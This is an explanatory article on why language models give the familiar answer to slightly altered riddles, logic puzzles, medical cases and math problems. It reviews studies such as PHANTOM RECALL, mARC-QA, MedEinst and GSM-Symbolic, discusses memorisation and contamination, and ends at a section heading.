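# Why language models fall back on familiar solutions when a task is slightly changed

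## What the failure is, and the background needed to follow it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and behind coding assistants. They solve many well-known problems correctly, but when someone alters one of these problems so that its usual answer becomes wrong, the model sometimes still gives the usual answer. Researchers and users have recorded this with riddles, mathematics problems and medical dilemmas. It also happens with software, where an assistant may restore the ordinary version of something a programmer changed on purpose.

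A riddle about a surgeon illustrates the failure. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the son goes to the emergency room, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The solver has to explain how this is possible, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the first of seven studies on the riddle by Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues (2022), over 70% of participants failed to reach that answer. Language models rarely have this trouble, because the riddle and its solution have circulated for some fifty years.

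The altered version has no crash and no dead father. An "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says that he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son, and the user asks how this is possible. There is no puzzle to solve, since surgeons generally don't operate on their own children. On 16 May 2024 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted ChatGPT's reply: "The surgeon is the boy's mother." A year later a blogger tried the same question on several chatbots for Ludditus' *Claude’s dirty secrets and… Grok would kill for money!* (2025), and Copilot, Gemini, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen3 all also answered that the surgeon was the mother. In the shared transcript from Mistral AI, the chatbot adds that the riddle challenges the assumption that the surgeon must be male, even though the user had specified a male surgeon. Of the chatbots on the blogger's list, only Grok answered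 that surgeons generally don't operate on family members.

One published chat per product shows that the error occurs but is little evidence of how often. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group, described a more formal study by Shelly Soffer and colleagues, dated 22 July 2025. They gave several commercial models a version of the surgeon riddle that explicitly said the boy's father was the surgeon, and some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. They also altered a standard medical ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered case the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

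### Terms and borderline cases

A *near variant* is a well-known problem with a small change that alters the correct answer or solution. The *canonical solution* is the answer, method or code that people usually give for the original, such as "his mother" for the surgeon riddle. *Reversion* means answering a near variant with the canonical solution. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for much the same thing, but also for borrowed explanations that no longer fit the altered puzzle.

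The change must alter the correct answer, and this requirement is easy to miss. In April 2025, participants in *Ask HN* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, traded prompts that models answer wrongly. In one prompt, a man and his cousin are in the crash. The man dies, and the surgeon calls the surviving cousin "my son". ChatGPT answered that the surgeon is the mother. Another participant pointed out that this could be true, since either of the cousin's parents could be the surgeon. The reply is careless because it treats one possibility as the only one. In Goodside's version, the same answer is false because the surgeon is male and the father.

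In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes another borderline case, in which he gave Goodside's riddle to Claude Sonnet 4. The model replied that the boy must have two fathers. In the transcript, which Willison posted under the name simonw (2025), the model mentions "the man who died in the crash", although the prompt contains neither a death nor a crash. When Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad, the model immediately agreed that he could.

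In this reply, the model brought back the original riddle's premise that the father is dead, and with it a contradiction to resolve. This is not reversion by the strict definition, because the model never gave the canonical answer as its solution and even remarked that the user's wording made the surgeon male. Counting only "mother" answers misses such replies, and counting every wrong answer mixes them with errors unrelated to the original riddle. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless one knows which count the researchers used.

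Some users don't consider any of this a failure. A participant in the Hacker News thread, who had also overlooked the word "cousin", observed that chatbots handle typing errors by answering the question the person meant to ask, and called the behaviour a feature. That explanation is reasonable when one word has changed, but much weaker for "emphatically male", which nobody types by accident, or for parents who have already agreed to a transfusion. A reply based on such a guess could also mention it, and Mistral's mentions no such guess.

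A model can also restate the changed detail correctly and still get the answer wrong. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) attributes the failure to oversight, saying that the model matches an altered puzzle to the common version and misses the edit. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, guarded against this in February 2025 with a standing instruction for Claude 3.7 to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Willison gave Sonnet 4 the same instruction, but the model still needed repeated prodding. The person who posted the cousin riddle had also seen models quote "a man and his cousin" correctly in one sentence and call the man a father in the next.

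### Training, and why a near variant is an odd input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training pushes down the penalty

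−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position t in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, in view of everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token that got a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and one that got 0.01 adds about 4.6. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Developers then train chatbots further, on conversations and on ratings of answers, but the finished chatbot still writes one token after another.

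The *training distribution* describes the source of the training text by what kinds of text occur in it and how often. Nobody can write it down in full, and in practice people use the term for the mixture of web pages, books, code and conversations that the developers gathered. The original surgeon riddle presumably occurs many times in any such mixture, followed closely by the answer "mother". Goodside's version must have been very rare before 2024.

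An input is *out-of-distribution* when it differs from the examples a model learned from in a way that matters for the task. That condition is needed because almost every prompt is a new string of words, and most of that novelty is harmless. An unusual surname in a letter to a landlord, for example, causes no difficulty. A typical harmful case would be an image classifier trained only on photographs of roads in daylight and then used at night. A simple brightness check would flag the new pictures.

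A near variant gives no such signal. Surgeons, fathers, sons and the refusal to operate all occur in familiar text, usually together, and only this exact combination is new. The closing question, "How is this possible?", is also a stock phrase, and it is slightly misleading because it implies a contradiction where there is none. The altered riddle is very similar to the original on any measure of surface likeness, but its correct answer is different. Machine learning relies heavily on the fact that similar inputs usually call for similar outputs. This regularity lets a model solve the original riddle when somebody retells it with a daughter and a dentist, but it steers the model toward the wrong answer on a near variant.

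In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) call altered riddles out-of-distribution, arguing that models could not have seen them in training. The riddles use ordinary words in an ordinary style, so the label is defensible only if it means that the training text lacks each altered wording paired with its answer.

A *prior* is the probability a model assigns to an output before taking into account the details of the current prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general look of the surgeon riddle makes "mother" 500 times as probable as "father", and that the phrase "who is also the boy's father" favors "father" by 100 to 1. "Mother" is still 5 times as probable. The numbers only illustrate how a detail can affect the probabilities without changing which answer is most probable, since a language model doesn't carry out this multiplication as a separate step.

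*Memorisation* means that a model's weights store specific training examples, or their solutions, so that the model can reproduce them. Fascendini and colleagues tested for it by supplying the opening of a riddle and checking whether the model continued it nearly word for word. Memorisation leads to errors when the model gives a stored solution to a problem it doesn't fit, but it is not itself an error. A student who knows a proof by heart can still notice that an exam question has dropped one of the assumptions.

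*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that it inflates scores, because a model can reproduce a solution it would not have worked out. Testers write near variants partly to avoid this problem. A variant becomes less effective once it is public, and one Hacker News participant said the cousin riddle was bound to end up in every model's training set.

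That makes isolated successes hard to interpret. In an undated comment on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, someone posted an unnamed model's reply to a version of the surgeon riddle in which the mother had been driving and now sits in the waiting room. The model correctly answered that the doctor is the boy's father, and called the question "a trick variant of the classic riddle". It may have worked out the answer from the wording, but its training data may equally have included altered surgeon riddles with explanations.

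A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI says it trained its o1 model to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. Many current products let the user or developer turn these steps on or off, so a report that a model failed on a near variant is incomplete unless it includes this setting.

### Other failures that resemble reversion

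Language models fail in several other ways, and people easily treat them all as the same problem. The best known is hallucination, which *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes as fabricating plausible but false statements and citations. For example, a participant in the Hacker News thread asked GPT-4o when "Marathon Crater" was discovered, and the model answered that a NASA rover had discovered it on Mars in April 2015. The crater doesn't exist, though the rover did reach a place called Marathon Valley.

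In a reversion, by contrast, the answer is usually correct for some other problem. "The surgeon is the boy's mother" is the correct solution to a famous riddle, which anyone can look up. The two failures do overlap. When Claude said that a man died in the crash, it invented a fact that was not in the prompt, but anyone who knows the original riddle can see where that fact came from. The invented discovery date of a crater has no comparable explanation.

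Models also give unstable answers when a question is merely reworded, a problem that *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* lists separately from fabrication. The model changes its answer even though the correct answer is the same. Reversion is close to the reverse, since the model keeps the old answer to a near variant whose correct answer is different. A single model can make both errors. A test that only paraphrases familiar problems can't detect reversion, because a model that always gave the canonical solution would get full marks.

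Reversion also differs from failing because a problem is longer or harder. If a tester replaces a multiplication of two-digit numbers with one of eight-digit numbers, a model without a calculator may well get it wrong, but its errors will vary and will hardly ever match the product of the original pair. In reversion, the wrong answer is the right answer to another problem. The surgeon riddle distinguishes the two kinds of failure unusually well because the change makes the problem trivial. Altered mathematics problems seldom distinguish them so clearly, because a small edit can add real work.

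### The candidate explanations

Psychologists have long known that people, too, can persist with a familiar method after the problem has changed, and they call this the *Einstellung* effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applies the term to models that answer medical questions. The term describes the behaviour but does not explain its cause in language models. Researchers and commentators have proposed several causes, some of which could operate together.

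One explanation is that next-token prediction rewards a model for making common continuations probable, so the common answer starts with an advantage that a small edit may not overcome. Another is that the answer stored in the weights and the answer supported by the prompt both influence the output, and the stored one sometimes prevails. A more ambitious proposal treats the stored solution as an attractor, a state to which a dynamical system returns from any nearby starting point, so a model given a slightly altered problem tends to return to the stored solution. The last explanation is drift in long reasoning, where a model's early steps take account of the change but its later steps return to the familiar solution.

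## How a familiar surface calls up a stored answer: altered riddles and puzzles

To measure how often models revert to the familiar answer, researchers need many riddles, repeated trials, and the original of each riddle for comparison. Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University ran such a test in 2026. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick while keeping the format and length much the same.

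In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This seems impossible, because one night after Sunday is Monday, but the solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, the question is still how this is possible, but he rides out on Monday, so the ordinary calendar explains it.

### Models and people fail in opposite directions

Nine models answered both versions of every riddle ten times, producing 5,400 answers. They were told to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. All ran with thinking mode, which adds reasoning steps, turned off, so the results apply only to quick answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers and labelled each one *inventive* if it relied on wordplay or another reinterpretation, or *literal* if it took the question at face value. A human coder checked 240 answers and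 agreed closely with these grades.

The researchers also tested 100 adults, each of whom answered six of the questions on paper with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. Across both kinds, the scores were nearly equal, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so the combined scores alone would have hidden the difference.

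Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive. People's errors on the originals were more mixed, with 57.6% of them literal. The models did adjust somewhat, giving inventive answers to 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the altered riddles. For people, the share of inventive answers fell from 63.3% to 11.6%.

The 90.8% includes both answers that repeated the original's solution and answers that made up a new trick, since both counted as inventive. Only the first kind is reversion, so the figure is not a rate of reversion. Some of these errors may come from a general habit of treating anything that resembles a riddle as a riddle.

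### Did the models remember the originals?

An accuracy gap alone is weak evidence that stored answers cause the errors, because the altered riddles could be worse questions, or the models could treat every question as a trick without having stored any particular solution. To examine this, Fascendini and colleagues compared the models' answers with the results of their memorisation test.

In that test, each model received the first 40% of every original and had to continue it. One riddle, whose answer is an echo, begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears". A model that has memorised it will add that the speaker has no body and comes alive with wind, which nobody could work out from the opening alone. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify a riddle. At 60%, much of the remaining text was a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without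 having memorised the riddle.

Each continuation received a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text. A score of 0.8 or more counted as near-verbatim. All nine models scored at least 0.8 on the echo riddle, but none did on some other riddles.

Finally, the researchers related these recall scores to whether the answers were correct, separately for the original and altered riddles. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. The odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when the recall score rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It was 1.43 for the originals and 0.76 for the altered versions. For a model with average accuracy, a one-standard-deviation rise in the recall score would raise accuracy from about 85% to 89% on an original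 riddle and lower it from about 51% to 44% on its variant.

This is stronger evidence than the gap because the two effects point in opposite directions. If the altered riddles were just bad questions, models would do badly on them whether or not they knew the originals. A general habit of looking for tricks wouldn't depend on knowing a particular riddle either. The analysis also gave each model and each riddle its own baseline, so weak models or hard riddles can't easily explain the result. The result therefore links a model's memory of a riddle to its failure on the variant of that same riddle.

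It is still a correlation. Nobody removed a riddle from the training data to see whether the variant then became easier. The check also measures memory for the wording of the question, and a model may know a solution without being able to recite the riddle. Nor does good recall make failure inevitable, as the scores of the individual models show:

| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Originals reproduced near-verbatim |
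|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the altered riddles right, far more than any other model. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced just as many of the originals but got only 34.6% of the altered riddles right, so unfamiliarity with the originals doesn't explain Gemini's higher score. The paper offers no explanation. Without Gemini, the average on altered riddles would fall from 51% to about 46%. Among the other eight models, the three that reproduced the fewest originals had the three highest scores on altered riddles. This fits the explanation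 that models fail by recalling memorized answers, though eight models are too few to prove much.

### PHANTOM RECALL: 149 altered logic puzzles

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a similar test on logic puzzles in October 2025. They took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, changing a number or a condition so that the answer changed and often became trivial. In a variant of the water-jug puzzle, for example, a man needs four litres to escape, but one jug already contains exactly four litres. He doesn't need to pour anything, so a reply of one pour is wrong.

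The researchers tested eleven models and describe the strongest ones as close to perfect on the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, at 59.7%. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 29.5%. Five open models that the researchers ran themselves scored between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen).

The study also looks at where the reasoning goes wrong. The researchers split chains of reasoning from the five open models into single steps, and each step into a premise and a conclusion. They used five categories:

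- a sound step, with a correct premise and a valid conclusion;
- a *deductive failure*, where a correct premise leads to a wrong conclusion;
- a *compounded failure*, where both are wrong;
- *fortuitous correctness*, where a wrong premise happens to lead to a right conclusion;
- a plain restatement, with no new conclusion.

About half of the steps were sound, and the two kinds of failure together made up roughly 25–35%. Among premise errors, the most common was insufficient evidence for the conclusion (24–27%), followed by assumptions the puzzle didn't state (21–23%). Another 18–22% distorted the puzzle's clues, as one would expect if a model confused the variant with the original.

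None of these categories shows whether a faulty step came from the original puzzle, so the step counts can't confirm Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' claim that phantom recall was one of the two dominant errors. The labels are also rough, because the GPT-4o-based grader that assigned them matched human annotators only 71% of the time. Differences of a few points between categories therefore mean little. The accuracy figures are more reliable, since three people checked the answers to all 149 variants and the automatic grader agreed with them about 96% of the time.

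For 43 of the more open-ended variants, the researchers also wrote a version that narrows the possible answers. In one puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The first version asks how the dog did it. The rewrite asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The usual solution is the frozen river, but rivers don't freeze on hot days, so the expected answer is the bald dog.

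Rewrites like this could have shown whether models fail because an open question lets them use the usual trick. However, the paper gives no separate score for the rewritten questions. The annotators also tried each new wording on the models under test and revised it until the answers were no longer ambiguous, so such a score would be weak evidence of how the same models handle new questions.

According to the abstract, models do much worse than humans on the variants, but the paper contains no scores from human solvers. The models date from October 2024 to May 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the 59.7% figure shows how severe the problem was in that period but does not measure the best current systems.

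### Ambiguous wording and suspected typing errors

The bald dog raises the objection that if an altered riddle has several defensible answers, some of the supposed errors may be fair readings. Fascendini and colleagues had registered a plan to accept one answer per question, but while grading they found questions with more than one valid answer. Nothing in the altered cowboy riddle, for example, contradicts the answer that the horse is named Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

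They therefore graded every answer twice. *Strict* scoring accepts only the intended answer. *Permissive* scoring also accepts listed alternatives that resolve the question logically, including the horse named Sunday. All the percentages given so far for the Princeton study come from permissive scoring, so they already count such answers as correct.

Ambiguity was probably not the main cause of the low scores, because most of the gap remained under permissive scoring. The models' odds of a correct answer were about 14 times as high on originals as on altered riddles under strict scoring, and still about 11 times as high under permissive scoring. People scored 77.4% on altered riddles by the strict standard and 80.5% by the permissive one, so most of them found the intended reading without difficulty.

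The list of alternative answers isn't complete. One altered riddle asks when the end of Christmas is, and only December 25 counts as correct, although in many churches the season lasts into January. But a few such items can't explain a gap of 34 points.

Models may also be treating the changed word as a typing error, which is harder to rule out. A reader who knows a riddle by heart is more likely to take a changed word for a slip than one who has never heard it. A model that was correcting the user's supposed mistake would therefore also have lower odds of answering correctly on riddles it remembers well. The human scores don't rule this out, because people who don't know the original have no reason to suspect a slip.

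Some of the edits, like the "emphatically male" surgeon, are too large to be mistaken for accidental errors. Another riddle originally described a map, which has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish. The altered version describes something that has the houses, trees and fish as well.

The models' explanations are better evidence, as two puzzles from PHANTOM RECALL show. The first alters a riddle in which three ants stand on the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go clockwise or all go counterclockwise, which is two of the eight possible combinations, so the probability of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the expected answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, and one of them explained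 that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Because that is a reasonable way to repair a garbled sentence (an ant can't pick randomly when there is only one option), this puzzle is poor evidence of reversion.

The second is about a condemned man who must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the usual riddle the lions haven't eaten in three years, so they are dead. All three models chose the lions and correctly repeated the figure of three days, but wrote that the lions would be dead or nearly harmless by then. If they had treated "days" as a typo, their explanations would have used three years. They instead attached the old justification to the new number, which makes the explanation wrong whichever room is safest. The answer key, which gives the fires as safest because they are in a fireplace,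 is debatable here too. The Princeton version avoids that dispute by leaving the first room empty.

### The human parallel

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of the *Einstellung* effect, people's tendency to persist with a familiar method, in 1942. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. In the practice problems the same method always worked, which was to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, and then pour off enough to fill C twice. The amount left is B − A − 2C. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of the problems, and three of them are enough to show the design:

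| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | none |
| Both methods work | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | A + C = 18 |
| Practised method fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 6 = 42 | A − C = 25 |

On the second problem, most people who had done the practice used the long method, while those without the practice added A and C. The long method is inefficient but not wrong, unless the experimenters ask for the shortest solution, as in *Mind the Trap*. The third problem is the real counterpart of a near variant, because the familiar method gives the wrong amount. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, note that many practised participants declare such a problem unsolvable, although newcomers solve it quickly.

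That reaction differs from reversion. Someone who tries the old method on the third problem gets 42 instead of 25 and can see that it has failed, even if they can't think of another. A riddle has no such check, so a model that answers "an echo" gets no sign that anything is wrong.

In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems, starting from none, and found that more practice made people worse at the later problems. This matches the Princeton link between better recall and failure on the variant, but the cause is clearer here because the experimenters decided how much practice each person got.

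People can remain fixed on a familiar solution even after they see that it is inadequate. Ellis and Reingold describe an experiment in which expert chess players had found a well-known checkmate in five moves, although a less familiar one took only three. The players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. Models behave similarly when they quote a changed detail and then answer the original riddle, though this similarity is not evidence that the same process causes both.

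The parallel also affects how to read the Princeton comparison, because the researchers left out the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle in question. Their participants therefore resemble Luchins's unpractised group, while the models resemble the practised one. The participants' 80.5% score shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who come to them fresh, but the study didn't test whether people who know all 30 originals by heart would avoid the models' mistakes.

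### Medical questions

In medicine, the familiar response is often a sound rule of thumb, but a model may apply it to a patient it doesn't fit. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Bernardo and colleagues present mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions they wrote to provoke this error. In one, a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, has become less alert. Doctors would normally worry about bleeding in the brain and order a head scan. But this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, and the right choice is to gather more information. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible, citing the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording.

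Other questions give a test result near the usual treatment threshold, then add a circumstance that makes the threshold irrelevant. About half the questions include an option to seek more information. The best models of late 2024 scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%.

Since the physicians also missed a third of the questions, Kim and colleagues checked whether the questions were flawed. They took the 20 that most of the physicians had got wrong and looked at how DeepSeek-R1, the best model, answered them over 15 runs. It was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. They argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That would be true of vague questions, but a good model would be consistently "wrong" on questions with a wrong answer key. They also inspected the eight questions that both the model and the physicians had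 missed, and found no systematic flaw.

A more serious limitation is that the questions aren't paired with ordinary versions of the same cases. When a model fails, we can't tell whether it could have solved the ordinary version, so some errors may come from difficulty or lack of knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown the questions measure the *Einstellung* effect specifically.

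Much the same group repeated the test with newer models. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, found that the strongest reasoning models had caught up with the physicians. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were also statistically level with the physicians. Models without reasoning still did poorly. The comparison included only five physicians, so the human average could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 75%. The questions are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which the paper doesn't test.

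*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test that does use matched pairs, reports less favorable results. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair replaces the evidence that distinguishes the first disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured reversion directly by counting how often a model that had diagnosed the first patient correctly gave the same diagnosis for the second. The rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the first patient correctly, it gave the correct new diagnosis for the second only 29% of the time, and some third diagnosis about 19% of the time.

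These rates probably overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the unaltered cases correctly. They also counted only the pairs whose first case a model had solved, which selected the patients for whom it already leaned toward the first disease. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96% of them, but Chen and colleagues report no scores for doctors diagnosing the altered cases, so it is unclear how often a person would make the same mistake.

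The difference in design may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro matched physicians on the mARC-QA questions but reverted in most of the MedEinst pairs that counted. A missing brain rules out a brain bleed, so a model that takes this fact into account will almost certainly draw the right conclusion. In MedEinst, however, the new evidence has to outweigh a description that otherwise still fits the first disease.

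## How to tell reversion from added difficulty: altered mathematics problems

A lower score is harder to interpret on altered mathematics problems than on altered riddles, because the edit often makes the problem more difficult. The score can also fall by chance, or contamination may have inflated the score on the originals. Comparing accuracy on the originals and the variants can't distinguish reversion from any of these causes.

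### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known early study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), came from Apple. It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with slots for names and numbers. Filling each template in 50 ways gave 5,000 questions that needed the same steps as the originals. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

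*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) objects to the statistics used by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Their significance test treated the score on the 100 source questions as exact, although 100 questions are a small sample. A model that scores 88% on them could easily have scored six points higher or lower on another 100 of the same kind, and Phi-3.5-mini's whole drop was 5.9 points. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They reply that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed copy of it, so any inconsistency is a sign of weak reasoning. This is a reasonable point about consistency, but it doesn't show that stored solutions cause the inconsistency.

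The new versions also had somewhat larger numbers, with more three-digit answers. To check whether this mattered, the Apple team examined the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions, a difference the team considered too small to matter. But errors add up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, this difference alone would lower accuracy by about two points, roughly a quarter of the model's eight-point drop.

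The paper's most quoted result comes from a second set of questions, each with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on these questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This kind of error is close to the opposite of reversion, because the usual method still works and a model that overlooked the added clause would have answered correctly.

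*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used 945 new ones, with clauses written by Opus 4.6. At first the models did about as badly as models had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant. Many of the others could reasonably affect the calculation, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the 117, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Opus did the sorting, it kept about three times as many questions, and the result was the same.

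The replication explains most of the effect, though perhaps not all of it. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so that problem doesn't seem ambiguous. The sorting may also have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. Strong models now have little trouble with problems at this level. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports a similar pattern for harder problems that it only reworded. Small models lost 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

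MGSM-Pro, a dataset described on researcher Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, applies the template method in nine languages. When the digits changed, accuracy dropped sharply in many languages with little training text. Models have presumably memorised fewer problems in those languages, so weak skills are at least as likely a cause as stored answers.

### A template that keeps the difficulty constant

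In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty by using a problem so simple that the choice of numbers hardly matters. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. N and M never exceed seven, so no version needs harder arithmetic than another.

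Each model was tested at least 30 times on every combination of wording and pair of numbers. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct across the versions and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while many other models averaged close to zero.

The researchers kept the first sentence and changed the question to rule out trouble with family relations or addition. One control asks how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models that had failed the original question did well on the controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models' difficulty is therefore in recognizing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters, which they do with some numbers but not with others.

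This design excludes added difficulty more convincingly than GSM-Symbolic does, but it doesn't demonstrate reversion. On the versions that models usually failed, their answers clustered on particular wrong numbers, but nobody has shown that those numbers are stored answers to an earlier problem. The template has no famous original for models to revert to, or at least it had none before it was published in May 2024.

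After the problem was published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved nearly every published version but did very poorly on an unpublished one that features both Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspected that the problem had leaked into Claude's training data, so they trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. Llama then reached close to 100% accuracy on most published versions but did poorly on the new one. Leakage could therefore produce this pattern, but it is uncertain whether it did in Claude's case, because so little time passed between the problem's publication and Claude's release.

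The answer to the Alice and Bob problem still has the form M + 1, so the familiar solution would have been right, but the models failed to apply it. The collapse is therefore not reversion either. Later reasoning models did better but were still uneven. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a standard set of competition problems and 59% on a version of the template about friends, while o3-mini's scores varied only slightly.

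### The reversion rate

Neither of these studies reports how often a wrong answer is the original's answer. That count is the most direct evidence of reversion, although some of the matches will be accidents. A model that slips in its arithmetic has to end up with some number, and small whole numbers come up often. The *reversion rate* corrects for this:

reversion rate = share of responses that equal the original's answer − share expected by chance

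One way to estimate the share of matches that occur by chance is to compare each response with the original answer to a different but similar problem and count the matches. Matches on variants whose correct answer is the same as the original's must also be excluded, since a model that solves such a variant properly has not reverted.

In the following invented example, two models answer 200 original problems and 200 variants, all with changed answers:

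| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on originals | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Correct on variants | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Wrong, equal to the original's answer | 46 (23%) | 6 (3%) |
| Wrong in some other way | 24 (12%) | 64 (32%) |
| Matches expected by chance | 3% | 3% |
| Reversion rate | 20% | 0% |

Both models lose 25 points, but only Model A reverts to the old answer. Model B gives it no more often than chance, so the variants are probably harder for it. A prompt that points out the change might help Model A but would do little for Model B.

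A high rate doesn't prove that the model could have solved the variant. Model A may have fallen back on the old answers because it couldn't solve the variants. The rate also misses cases where a model applies the old method to the new numbers, the mistake that gives 42 in Luchins's third jar problem.

### Edits that break the method

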